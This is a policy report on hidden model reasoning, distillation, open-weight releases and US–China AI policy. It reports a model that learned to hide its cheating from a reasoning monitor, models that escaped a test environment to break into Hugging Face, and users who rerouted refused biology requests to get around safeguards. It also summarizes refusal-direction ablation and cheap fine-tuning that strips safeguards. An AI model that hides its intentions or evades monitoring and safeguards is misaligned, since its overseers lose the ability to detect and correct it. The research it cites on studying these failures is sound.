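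Reading a model's full reasoning can make its misbehavior much easier to catch. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one model to watch another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, but only 60% when it saw just the actions and outputs. OpenAI can still run such a monitor on its own models, but a bank that uses an OpenAI agent can't run one on the agent's raw reasoning.

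Researchers also need full traces to study whether a model's stated reasoning matches its behavior. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and looked for cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Outside researchers could have repeated this experiment on Claude 3.7 but not with ordinary access to Claude 4, which returns only summarized reasoning, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). If a summary leaves out the hint, a researcher can't tell whether Claude or the summarizer omitted it.

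In a similar study, *Inference-Time-Compute: More Faithful?* (2025), James Chua and Owain Evans found that two reasoning models were much more likely than ordinary models to mention cues that had influenced them. They could not include o1, then the leading reasoning model, because OpenAI hid its reasoning. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, the 2026 study in which distillation raised a model's medical exam score but added errors to its reasoning, also relied on reading every step. Researchers can still do such work on open-weight models, but the results may not apply to Claude or GPT.

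### Summaries, special access and privacy

Companies mainly offer summaries in place of a model's full reasoning. A summary is often enough for a customer who wants to know roughly how Claude approached a problem. Claude will also explain its answers and actions or list its evidence if asked. But it writes these explanations afterwards, so they may leave out what actually led to the answer.

Some researchers get more access. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, read the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's o3 for a joint study in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute contributed findings on how well outsiders can monitor Mythos 5's reasoning. These arrangements preserve some of the most important safety work, but the company chooses who takes part, and other researchers can't easily check the results.

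Anthropic has formal programs that relax its safeguards for verified users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* points to both but offers no equivalent for AI researchers. A similar program could give selected academics full reasoning traces for a limited set of questions. That would leak some reasoning, but far less than the billions of tokens that distillers have collected.

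Hiding a model's reasoning also has a safety benefit, which OpenAI cited for o1, because the company doesn't have to train the reasoning to look presentable. Baker and colleagues found that a model penalized for suspicious thoughts learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Raw reasoning that only the company reads may therefore remain more informative, but this is useful only if the company checks it and reports what it finds.

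Encryption and the account limits on some thinking blocks also protect privacy, because Claude's reasoning can repeat a customer's medical details or a company's plans. Encryption benefits every API customer, including those who never wanted to read the reasoning.

### Software that developers have to rewrite

Preserved thinking makes Claude reject a conversation whose earlier parts have changed, which creates work for honest developers. Many agents summarize older messages to save space during a long task, a practice called compaction. Anthropic thinks compaction is probably the most common reason developers need to change their software. Inserting reminders into earlier messages or changing the available tools midway through a conversation can also cause a rejection.

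Anthropic offers replacements for some of these techniques, though its compaction service and its method for changing tools are still in beta. Its own products, including Claude Code, handle the new rule automatically. Companies that build on the API, some of which compete with Claude Code, must adapt to it themselves. They also benefit, because the API can reuse more of its earlier processing when conversations are unchanged, which lowers costs and response times.

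Developers who drop the affected reasoning as a stopgap may pay for extra tokens. If Claude redid 2,000 tokens of reasoning at each of 20 steps, the task would cost 80 cents more at Opus 5.5's list price. A company that runs 10,000 such tasks a month would pay an extra $8,000 a month.

The encryption that protects private information also makes that information harder to remove. For example, if a customer pastes a password into a support chat and the developer later deletes it from the saved conversation, Anthropic tells developers to also delete every thinking block that came after the password. Claude then continues without that reasoning.

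When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, another model takes over automatically, but API customers have to set up this fallback themselves. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) says developers must include the setting in every request. If a company added it to ordinary messages but forgot the retry button or subagents, its customers would see refusals when those requests were blocked.

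### Wrongly blocked requests

Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still block legitimate requests and charge for them. But Anthropic's classifiers for reasoning extraction have a false-positive rate below 0.1%, which most customers could ignore.

But the errors probably aren't spread evenly. Developers often ask a model to fill in a "reasoning" field before its answer, to check the result or improve its accuracy. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists such fields among the common causes of these refusals. A company whose standard prompt includes the field could have many requests blocked at once, while most others have none. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, so the developer has to rewrite the prompt.

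The table shows how Claude Opus 5.5 treats four kinds of flagged request. In the API, the fallbacks work only if the customer has set them up.

| Subject | What happens | Charge if Claude blocks it before any output |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting reasoning | No model answers | Yes |
| Frontier AI development | Opus 5 answers | Yes |
| Biology | Opus 5 answers | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | No |

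When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that it blocked before any output. It added the charges in the table later. A blocked request also counts toward the customer's usage limit.

A classifier with a low false-positive rate can still block more legitimate requests than attacks. Suppose that 1,000 of a million requests are attempts to extract reasoning. If the classifier catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it also blocks about 1,000 legitimate requests, which is more than half of all the requests it blocks. That share would be lower if attacks were more common.

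Charges for refused requests are small for most customers, though a student on a small budget might notice them. A request with 100,000 input tokens, which is plausible for an agent halfway through a long task, costs 40 cents on Opus 5.5. Software that automatically resent it five times would add $2 to the bill and probably get the same refusal each time.

Students and small companies also face more checks before they can use Claude. In February, Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, because distillers most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Honest researchers and founders use the same routes to get cheap or special access. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how long the checks take or how many honest applicants fail them.

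## Would restricting American open-weight releases slow China down?

Restricting American open-weight releases would probably do little to slow Chinese developers now. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so Chinese developers who lost access to American weights could still download better ones. A restriction would matter more if an American company released the weights of a model nearly as capable as the best closed models. Until then, it would mostly push American companies, researchers and foreign governments toward Chinese models, which many of them already use.

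### What Washington has considered

*Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, a chapter of a July 2024 report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), compares three options: restricting the weights of powerful models, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, and promoting openness. NTIA recommended against restrictions for the time being. It judged open weights by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of other available technology. The same test works for competition with China, where a release matters only for what it adds to the models Chinese developers already have.

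The department's AI Diffusion Rule followed on January 13, 2025. It required licenses to export certain closed models' weights and limited exports of large chip clusters, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). The rule exempted published weights of any size, and its control on closed weights applied only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than any open-weight model was known to have used.

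The exemption also covered some closed models. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the rule didn't control a model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a company wouldn't have needed a license to export a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶, but would have needed one for a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶. *The Open Weight Paradox* criticizes the rule for leaving most open development outside its controls. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

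In January 2025, just after DeepSeek's R1 drew worldwide attention, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban exports of American AI technology to China and imports of Chinese AI technology. Violators would have faced up to 20 years in prison. Publishing a model's weights might have counted as an export, because anyone in China can download them. The Senate doesn't appear to have voted on the bill.

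The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instead left the decision to publish weights to developers and called for government support for open models, partly because they could become global standards in business and research.

In 2026 the argument has been mostly about Chinese open weights. In July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused the company of covert distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) also cites an Axios source close to the administration, who said that every three to five months, leading AI labs or their allies lobby the administration to ban open-weight models.

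On July 24, more than 200 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI but not Anthropic, signed Microsoft's letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By September, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), Zhou found in October that the government had not put Chinese developers on the Entity List, its export blacklist, over distillation, and was instead turning to procurement bans and support for American open models.

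### Legal obstacles

American export regulations generally exclude information published for anyone to use, and weights on a public website normally qualify. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work only at certain chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The government would therefore have to stop a company before it published. The Commerce Department could try to narrow the exclusion, but a company could then sue under the First Amendment.

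The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused permission for both the source code and a paper describing the method. Lawfare recounts that Bernstein sued and won in a district court, which held that the code and the paper were speech. The court ruled that requiring a license to publish them was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the courts settled the matter.

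People can read source code but not weights. Lawfare's account of Bernstein's case is part of an argument that weights generally aren't protected speech. Another Lawfare essay argues that language models have a clear claim to the strictest protection because they model expressive activity. Under that standard, the government would need a compelling reason for a restriction and could restrict no more than necessary. It would struggle to justify blocking a model weaker than those Chinese developers already publish, but it would have a better case for blocking a frontier model with dangerous capabilities.

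Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) considers the question unsettled but recommends building speech protections into any licensing system regardless. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), for example, the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to give filmmakers prompt access to a court. A company that voluntarily keeps its weights private raises no First Amendment problem.

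### What a download gives away

The case for restriction is that once developers publish a model's weights, they can't ban customers, check traffic or hide the model's reasoning. Anyone who downloads the model can also generate as much text as their own computers allow.

Open weights also make classical distillation possible. Anyone who downloads the weights can continue training the model instead of training one from scratch, and can study its design, such as the number of layers and how the model divides work among them. The weights don't directly reveal the training data or the failed experiments that led to the design.

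Downloading an open-weight model can save a lot of computing. Meta reported using 30.8 million GPU hours to train the biggest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in July 2024. At $2 per GPU hour, the price DeepSeek assumed when it quoted the cost of V3, that comes to about $62 million. Other companies could download the finished model for free.

Downloaders can also remove safeguards cheaply. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish spent less than $200 retraining versions of Llama 2 to answer harmful requests. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, then refused less than 1% of the requests in their tests. The July industry letter, which opposes restrictions, concedes that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

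Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that this argument misunderstands how markets create value. Ball's worry has some basis, since a cheap model that is nearly as good can force a closed developer to cut its prices. But Chinese models already put that pressure on American companies, and restricting Ergo would not remove it.

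### How Chinese developers used Llama

Llama saved Chinese developers substantial work when it was among the best models they could download. The original version, released in February 2023, handled Chinese poorly and split many Chinese characters into several tokens each. Within months, researchers in China had added thousands of Chinese tokens to its vocabulary and trained it further on Chinese text. Starting from Llama let them skip most of the initial training and concentrate on the language.

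Chinese companies also borrowed Llama's design. 01.AI, a startup founded by Kai-Fu Lee, released its Yi model in November 2023. Outside developers noticed that its structure was nearly identical to Llama's, with two components renamed. 01.AI acknowledged using Llama's architecture but said it had trained the parameters from scratch on its own data. DeepSeek's first language model also largely followed Llama's detailed design. Borrowing the design let both companies skip some experiments, but they still had to pay for their own training.

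Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at three Chinese institutions, two of them under the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model into a military tool called ChatBIT. They trained it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to help gather intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta said the use was unauthorized because its license prohibited military applications, but the company had no practical way to prevent it.

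ChatBIT shows that a license won't keep a published model away from a military, but it is much weaker evidence that Llama gave China an important military advantage. The researchers said the tool outperformed some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but they didn't explain how they measured this. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that training on so few records could have added much, because developers train large models on trillions of tokens. Reuters found no evidence that the army had put ChatBIT into service.

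American models soon lost their central place. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of important open-weight releases, with eight from 2023 and 2024: four Llama models, two from the French company Mistral, and two from DeepSeek. Nine of the ten from January 2025 to August 2026 are Chinese, and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss. DeepSeek still used Llama in January 2025, but by then it was training Llama models on the outputs of its own model, R1, to make small versions of R1.

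Downloading even a large open-weight model may save a skilled developer less than the model cost to train. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 2.8 million GPU hours, an eleventh of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B, which was released five months earlier. DeepSeek reported that V3 scored better on most tests, so it had little reason to build on Meta's model.

### When would withholding weights matter?

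A rough upper limit on how long withholding an American model could delay a leading Chinese developer is:

delay from withholding = Chinese model's lag − American release's lag

Both lags are in months behind the closed frontier, and a negative result counts as zero delay. The table uses invented releases, and it includes two possible Chinese lags because estimates of the real lag vary with the test used.

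| American open-weight release | Delay if the best Chinese model is 3 months behind | If it is 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months behind the frontier | 0 months | 1 month |
| 2 months behind | 1 month | 5 months |
| Level with the frontier | 3 months | 7 months |

The case for a restriction is therefore much stronger if an American company publishes a frontier model, because a Chinese developer could then match it on the day of release. The developer would still need its own research to get ahead. Adapting the model to its products might also take weeks, so withholding the weights would delay it by somewhat less than the table shows.

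A model that trails overall can still be better at something useful. Amazon (2026) released Ergo on December 1 and compared it with other models on public benchmarks and on private tasks from its own businesses. The scores below are out of 100, and the last column gives the best closed model's score on each test.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software engineering (private) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
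| Very long tasks (private) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 |
| Code quality (private) | 32.1 | 28.1 | 51.6 |
| DeepSWE (public) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (public) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 |

Kimi scores higher on these public tests, and Ergo on the private ones. If the private results are a better guide, Moonshot might learn something from Ergo about long software tasks. But Amazon took the private tasks from its own work and designed Ergo for that kind of work, so a fair private test by someone else might rank the models differently. Ergo is also far behind the closed models on very long tasks, so a Chinese developer would gain much more there by learning from Claude, if it could get access.

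Chinese developers short of chips might also study how Ergo runs so efficiently. It averaged 14.3 minutes per software task in Amazon's tests, compared with 21.7 for Kimi. Some of that advantage may come from the model's design and some from the servers it ran on, and developers who download the model would get only the design.

A policy change in Beijing could make American weights more important. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that cover deploying models abroad. The draft exempts technology already in the public domain and offers simplified licenses for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report. Chinese officials had also discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (August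 2026), Webster thought Beijing had not decided how to balance openness against control.

If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, smaller Chinese developers might turn to American ones. Moonshot and DeepSeek would still have their own unpublished work, so withholding American weights would do little more to slow them than it would now. It would hurt users elsewhere much more, because they would lose both sources.

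### Who still publishes, and who stopped

Amazon says customers want open weights so they can run a model on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data. It also has a commercial reason to provide them, since it can sell customers the cloud computing to run a model it gives away. NVIDIA, which publishes the Nemotron models, similarly earns money from the chips used to run them. OpenAI and Anthropic depend far more on selling access to their models.

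Other American releases are considerably weaker than Ergo. In Amazon's comparison, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 56.6% on DeepSWE and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 3.7%. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, but kept its more capable models closed. Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model.

Meta was the most important American publisher of open-weight models until 2025. That July, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Meta was also spending heavily to catch up after Llama 4 disappointed many developers that spring, so it had more to lose by giving competitors its best work. But Mozilla reported in September 2026 that a major American laboratory had returned to open weights, probably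 meaning Meta.

The leading laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026). They therefore already do most of what a legal restriction would require. In the short term, it would mainly affect companies such as Amazon and NVIDIA, whose models Chinese developers have less need to copy.

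### What researchers would lose

Some research is impossible through an API because it requires access to a model's internal activity. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues studied why models refuse harmful requests. They recorded the internal states of 13 open-weight models as the models read harmful and harmless requests, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference gave a direction r, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from each internal state x:

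x′ = x − (r · x)r

For example, if r is (1, 0) and x is (3, 4), then x′ is (0, 4). The first number, which carried the refusal signal, becomes zero, and the second stays the same. Real internal states have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. With this one direction removed, the models mostly stopped refusing.

Safety researchers learned from the study how fragile these safeguards are, but anyone with the weights also gained an easy way to disable them. Opponents of open weights can fairly count this as a harm, although researchers at a closed company might have found the same weakness and not disclosed it.

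If a law banned new American open-weight releases, academics could continue this kind of work on Chinese models and on the American weights they already have, which nobody can take back. But outsiders would know less and less about how American models work.

American developers would also lose improvements made by outsiders. In 2023, researchers at the University of Washington found a way to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on a single chip by cutting the graphics memory required from more than 780 gigabytes to less than 48. Other outsiders used Llama models to develop YaRN, a method for handling longer texts. DeepSeek later used YaRN in V3, so some of the benefit of American openness went to China. American developers can benefit from Chinese openness too, by studying the designs DeepSeek and Moonshot have published.

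### Who already depends on Chinese weights

Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models, used a Chinese open model to analyze a July 2026 attack on its systems. OpenAI models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken in. As Uren describes, the company first tried leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the attack commands it needed to send them. It then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, which kept its sensitive data in-house. The model processed more than 17,000 recorded events, and the company finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

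Ordinary commercial use is growing too. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), the best Chinese models can now do many of the coding and agent tasks that built Anthropic's revenue. The paper also reports that Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

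*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts Chinese open-weight models at about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, up from less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024. These figures overstate the Chinese share of the whole market because OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and often look for low prices, but that share is clearly growing.

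Foreign governments often start from someone else's weights because they can't afford to train a large model from scratch. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of 40 language-model projects that disclosed how they were built, 19 used an existing open-weight model, 17 started from scratch, and 4 did both. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen.

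Just Security warned in August that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China and would shift the spread of open AI toward Chinese models. That shift is likely, because a government or company that needs to run a model itself can't replace an open model like Ergo with a closed one like Claude. How much harm the shift would do is less certain. By Amazon's figures, a company that switched from Ergo to Kimi K3.1 Pro would pay only about 12% more per software task, but would wait about 50% longer for the result.

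Security could matter more than price. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier to trick than American ones into ignoring their safeguards or following an attacker's instructions. Several also wrote less secure code for some users than for others. A company can test for such faults and fix some, but it may not find them all. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) therefore calls for the government to make developing safer American alternatives a national priority.

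### Concentration of power

Supporters of open weights also worry about leaving advanced AI in the hands of a few companies. The July letter argues that closed models can go wrong in ways outsiders can't detect and create a few single points of failure. Customers experienced one such failure in June, when they lost Claude Fable 5 overnight because a dispute between Anthropic and the government led to its suspension, whereas nobody could have switched off a copy running on a customer's own servers.

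Open weights give this power mostly to large companies, universities and hosting services, because most individuals can't afford the hardware. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, or 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each, before the model processed any text. Competition among hosting services still lowers prices and gives customers alternatives.

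Many of the letter's signatories sell chips, cloud computing or services built on open models, and Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, also signed. The signatories' commercial stake doesn't make their argument wrong, but it helps explain why they give much less attention to the risk that someone will misuse a model that nobody can withdraw.

### Options between a ban and full release

A company could delay publishing a model. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing four progressively larger versions between February and November while it watched for misuse. Elon Musk's xAI published the weights of Grok 2 in August 2025, about a year after launching the model. A delay is effective against copying if it lasts until Chinese developers have models at least as good.

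The last generation of American closed models may already be no better than what Chinese developers have. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on all 12 tests and Claude Opus 4.8 on 11. Releasing the weights of either American model would therefore do little to raise the abilities of a leading Chinese developer. But it would reveal how OpenAI or Anthropic designs its models, which could help that developer more than the scores suggest. The American company would also lose sales, because any host could offer the same model at a lower price.

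The Manhattan Institute proposes compensating the laboratories for such losses. The laboratories want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. Under the proposal, they would receive it in return for publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers could then plan around future American releases instead of defaulting to Qwen or DeepSeek.

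Another option is to restrict only models above a threshold. A limit on training compute is easy to apply, but it can miss a capable model that was trained efficiently, as DeepSeek's V3 showed. Capability is closer to what matters but harder to measure, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it after the test. OpenAI addressed this before releasing gpt-oss by trying to train the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model still fell short of OpenAI's closed o3 and added only marginally to the biological capabilities already available in open models.

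A fixed limit on models' hacking ability might stop Amazon from publishing a model even though Z.ai had already published a more dangerous one. A limit that moved with the best available open-weight model, as the Diffusion Rule's computing limit did, would avoid this, but it would also let the world's most permissive developer set the American standard.

Just Security favors deciding how to release each model based on its risks instead of trying to keep public information from particular countries. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers of release between fully open and fully closed. A company might give vetted researchers the weights and offer everyone else an API. Meta gave the weights of the first Llama only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them within about a week. Letting researchers study the model on the company's servers would be safer but would give them less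 independence.

Developers can also remove dangerous material before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept their other abilities and resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, far more than it usually takes to undo a model's learned refusals. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

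Filtering an open model's training data makes the model safer without making it much less useful to a competitor. A competitor could still use a model with no knowledge of dangerous viruses to train another model to program. Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. Filtering and testing fit that approach, and the case for them doesn't depend on whether withholding American weights would slow China down.

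## Should companies or the government set the limits?

Companies can detect and block copying better than the government can, but only the government can make all of them refuse the same customers. A company that bans Chinese-controlled customers on its own may send them to its competitors. So far, the government has mostly left the decision to the companies. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law against distillation, and the Commerce Department did not appear to have blacklisted any Chinese developer for it.

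### Why one company's ban may delay nobody

Suppose three American companies have about equally good models, and each earns $200 million a year from Chinese-linked customers. A Chinese developer can learn what it wants from any one of the three.

| Companies that stop selling | Yearly sales they give up | Delay to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| One | $200 million | None |
| Two | $400 million | None |
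| All three | $600 million | Some |

If the delay is worth $250 million a year to each company, each gains $50 million by withdrawing together with the other two. But the customers they turn away will look for another seller. A company that stayed after the other two left could pick up all $600 million in sales, far more than the delay is worth to it. Each company therefore has a reason to break the agreement and to suspect that the others will.

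If the delay is worth only $150 million to each company, the companies have no reason even to agree to withdraw, though the country might still want them to. Suppose the delay is worth another $300 million to everyone else, including people who get more time to fix software flaws. The total benefit is then $750 million against a cost of $600 million, but the companies bear the whole cost and get only $450 million of the benefit. They would withdraw only if the government ordered or paid them to.

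This reasoning depends on the models being close substitutes. If only one company's model has a particular skill, that company can delay the skill's spread on its own. Even a joint withdrawal by American companies would delay nobody if a European or Chinese model were just as useful to copy.

Anthropic reported that when safeguards spoiled Zhipu's attempt to copy hacking skills from Claude Fable, Zhipu moved to another American company's leading model and to the older Claude Opus 4.6. Because Opus 4.6 is also Anthropic's model, an agreement among companies would have to cover their older models as well as their newest ones.

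Anthropic found similar behavior on a platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where it isn't sold. Claude refused some of the scientists' biology requests, so the platform's developers sent requests of that kind to a competitor's model. They also wrote a test that failed if one reached Claude.

Both cases involve safeguards, not customer bans, and both come from Anthropic, which would benefit if its competitors tightened their rules. Still, people who switch models when a request is refused would probably also switch when they are refused an account.

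### Sharing warnings

Companies can cooperate without agreeing on which customers to serve. By early April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. When one company detects a pattern of attack, it warns the others.

Suppose a proxy service opens accounts with all three companies, and each has a 50% chance of spotting it. If they share their findings, one detection is enough for all three to block the service, which raises each company's chance of blocking it from 50% to 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). The gain is smaller if the companies tend to miss the same tricks.

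Sharing warnings also spreads mistakes. If each of three companies wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 honest customers and the others act on every warning, about 3 in 1,000 lose access to all three. Companies can reduce this harm by investigating flagged customers before banning them.

Even good warnings may not keep a determined operator out for long. In May, Anthropic banned the accounts behind the life-science platform, helped partners take down its relay networks, and told the affected AI companies and the authorities, but the operator was back within days.

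Competition law limits what the companies can share. Just Security cites an April Bloomberg report that they were limiting what they shared because they weren't sure what antitrust guidance allowed. A narrow exchange of security information would probably survive in court, since judges would weigh its benefits against any harm to competition, but cautious company lawyers may still delay it.

The government has solved a similar problem before. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law shouldn't prevent legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and Congress wrote that protection into law the next year. The Law Reform Institute has asked the two agencies for a similar statement on distillation.

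An agreement to refuse the same customers would be much riskier legally than sharing the signs of a fraudulent account. American courts treat some group boycotts as illegal without weighing their benefits. A 1982 law keeps much export business outside American antitrust law, so a boycott of customers abroad might be legal. A boycott that also covered Chinese companies' American subsidiaries would be harder to defend. The companies can share warnings fairly safely, but they may need the government's help to solve the problem in the three-company example.

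### What Washington had done by December

In an April memorandum known as NSTM-4, the White House accused Chinese actors of copying American models and made four commitments, listed in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). The government would tell American AI companies about the attackers and their tactics, help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. NSTM-4 is a policy statement and imposes no penalties.

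The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments. It also sent a formal protest to Beijing. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander".

In the Lawfare column *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) thought these measures would make some difference but wouldn't stop the copying. They reminded him of the ineffective measures Washington used during 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft. He was most disappointed that the memo didn't mention tighter chip export controls, which he considered the government's most effective tool.

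| Measure | Date | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks by cloud providers | January 2024 | Make companies that rent out computing power verify foreign customers | Proposed, apparently never finalized |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | April 15, 2026 | Name distillers publicly and allow sanctions | Approved by a House committee, not law |
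| NSTM-4 | April 23, 2026 | Commits the government to sharing information and exploring penalties | In effect |
| BLADE Act | August 2026 | Require blacklisting and sanctions, with a presidential waiver | Introduced in the Senate, not law |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | October 2026 | Create voluntary standards for preventing distillation | House bill, not law |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 by a vote of 43–0 on April 22 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). Just Security suggested that Congress might add it to the annual defense bill. By mid-October, the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). A month later, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged Congress to pass H.R. 8283.

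The October bill, the mildest, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for preventing one. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor, fears China will stay 6 to 12 months behind the United States for 5–10% of the cost, then overtake it if the American market falters.

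The 2024 proposal on identity checks covers computing power that customers use to run their own software, so it probably wouldn't apply to someone who only buys Claude's answers. The government could write a similar rule for frontier models. But according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), resellers already get past such checks by making fake identity documents and, if those fail, traveling to low-income countries to recruit real people to complete the checks in person.

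### Blacklists and sanctions

The government can already punish a distiller without a new law. AEI's *Trump Should Crack Down on Chinese AI Distillation* (2026) argued in October that the administration had several tools available, mainly the Entity List and financial sanctions.

Suppliers need a Commerce Department license to send any goods, software or technology covered by American export rules to a company on the Entity List, and the department often presumes it will refuse. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide whom to add to the list.

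The list is better at restricting chips than access to models. American export rules have generally not treated the use of software over the internet as an export, so listing a company doesn't necessarily stop it from buying model outputs. Blocking sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would rule out selling the company access to a model, because they freeze its property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it.

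Putting a company on the Entity List may do little to prevent distillation. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, yet Anthropic caught it distilling Claude in the summer of 2026. The threat of listing also can't deter a company that is already listed.

The administration has been reluctant to blacklist other developers. In June, officials from several agencies approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

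In November, the Commerce Department added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. One was a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reported that the department cited a risk that the companies would divert advanced chips. That month, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP were still recommending that the government impose costs on illicit extraction.

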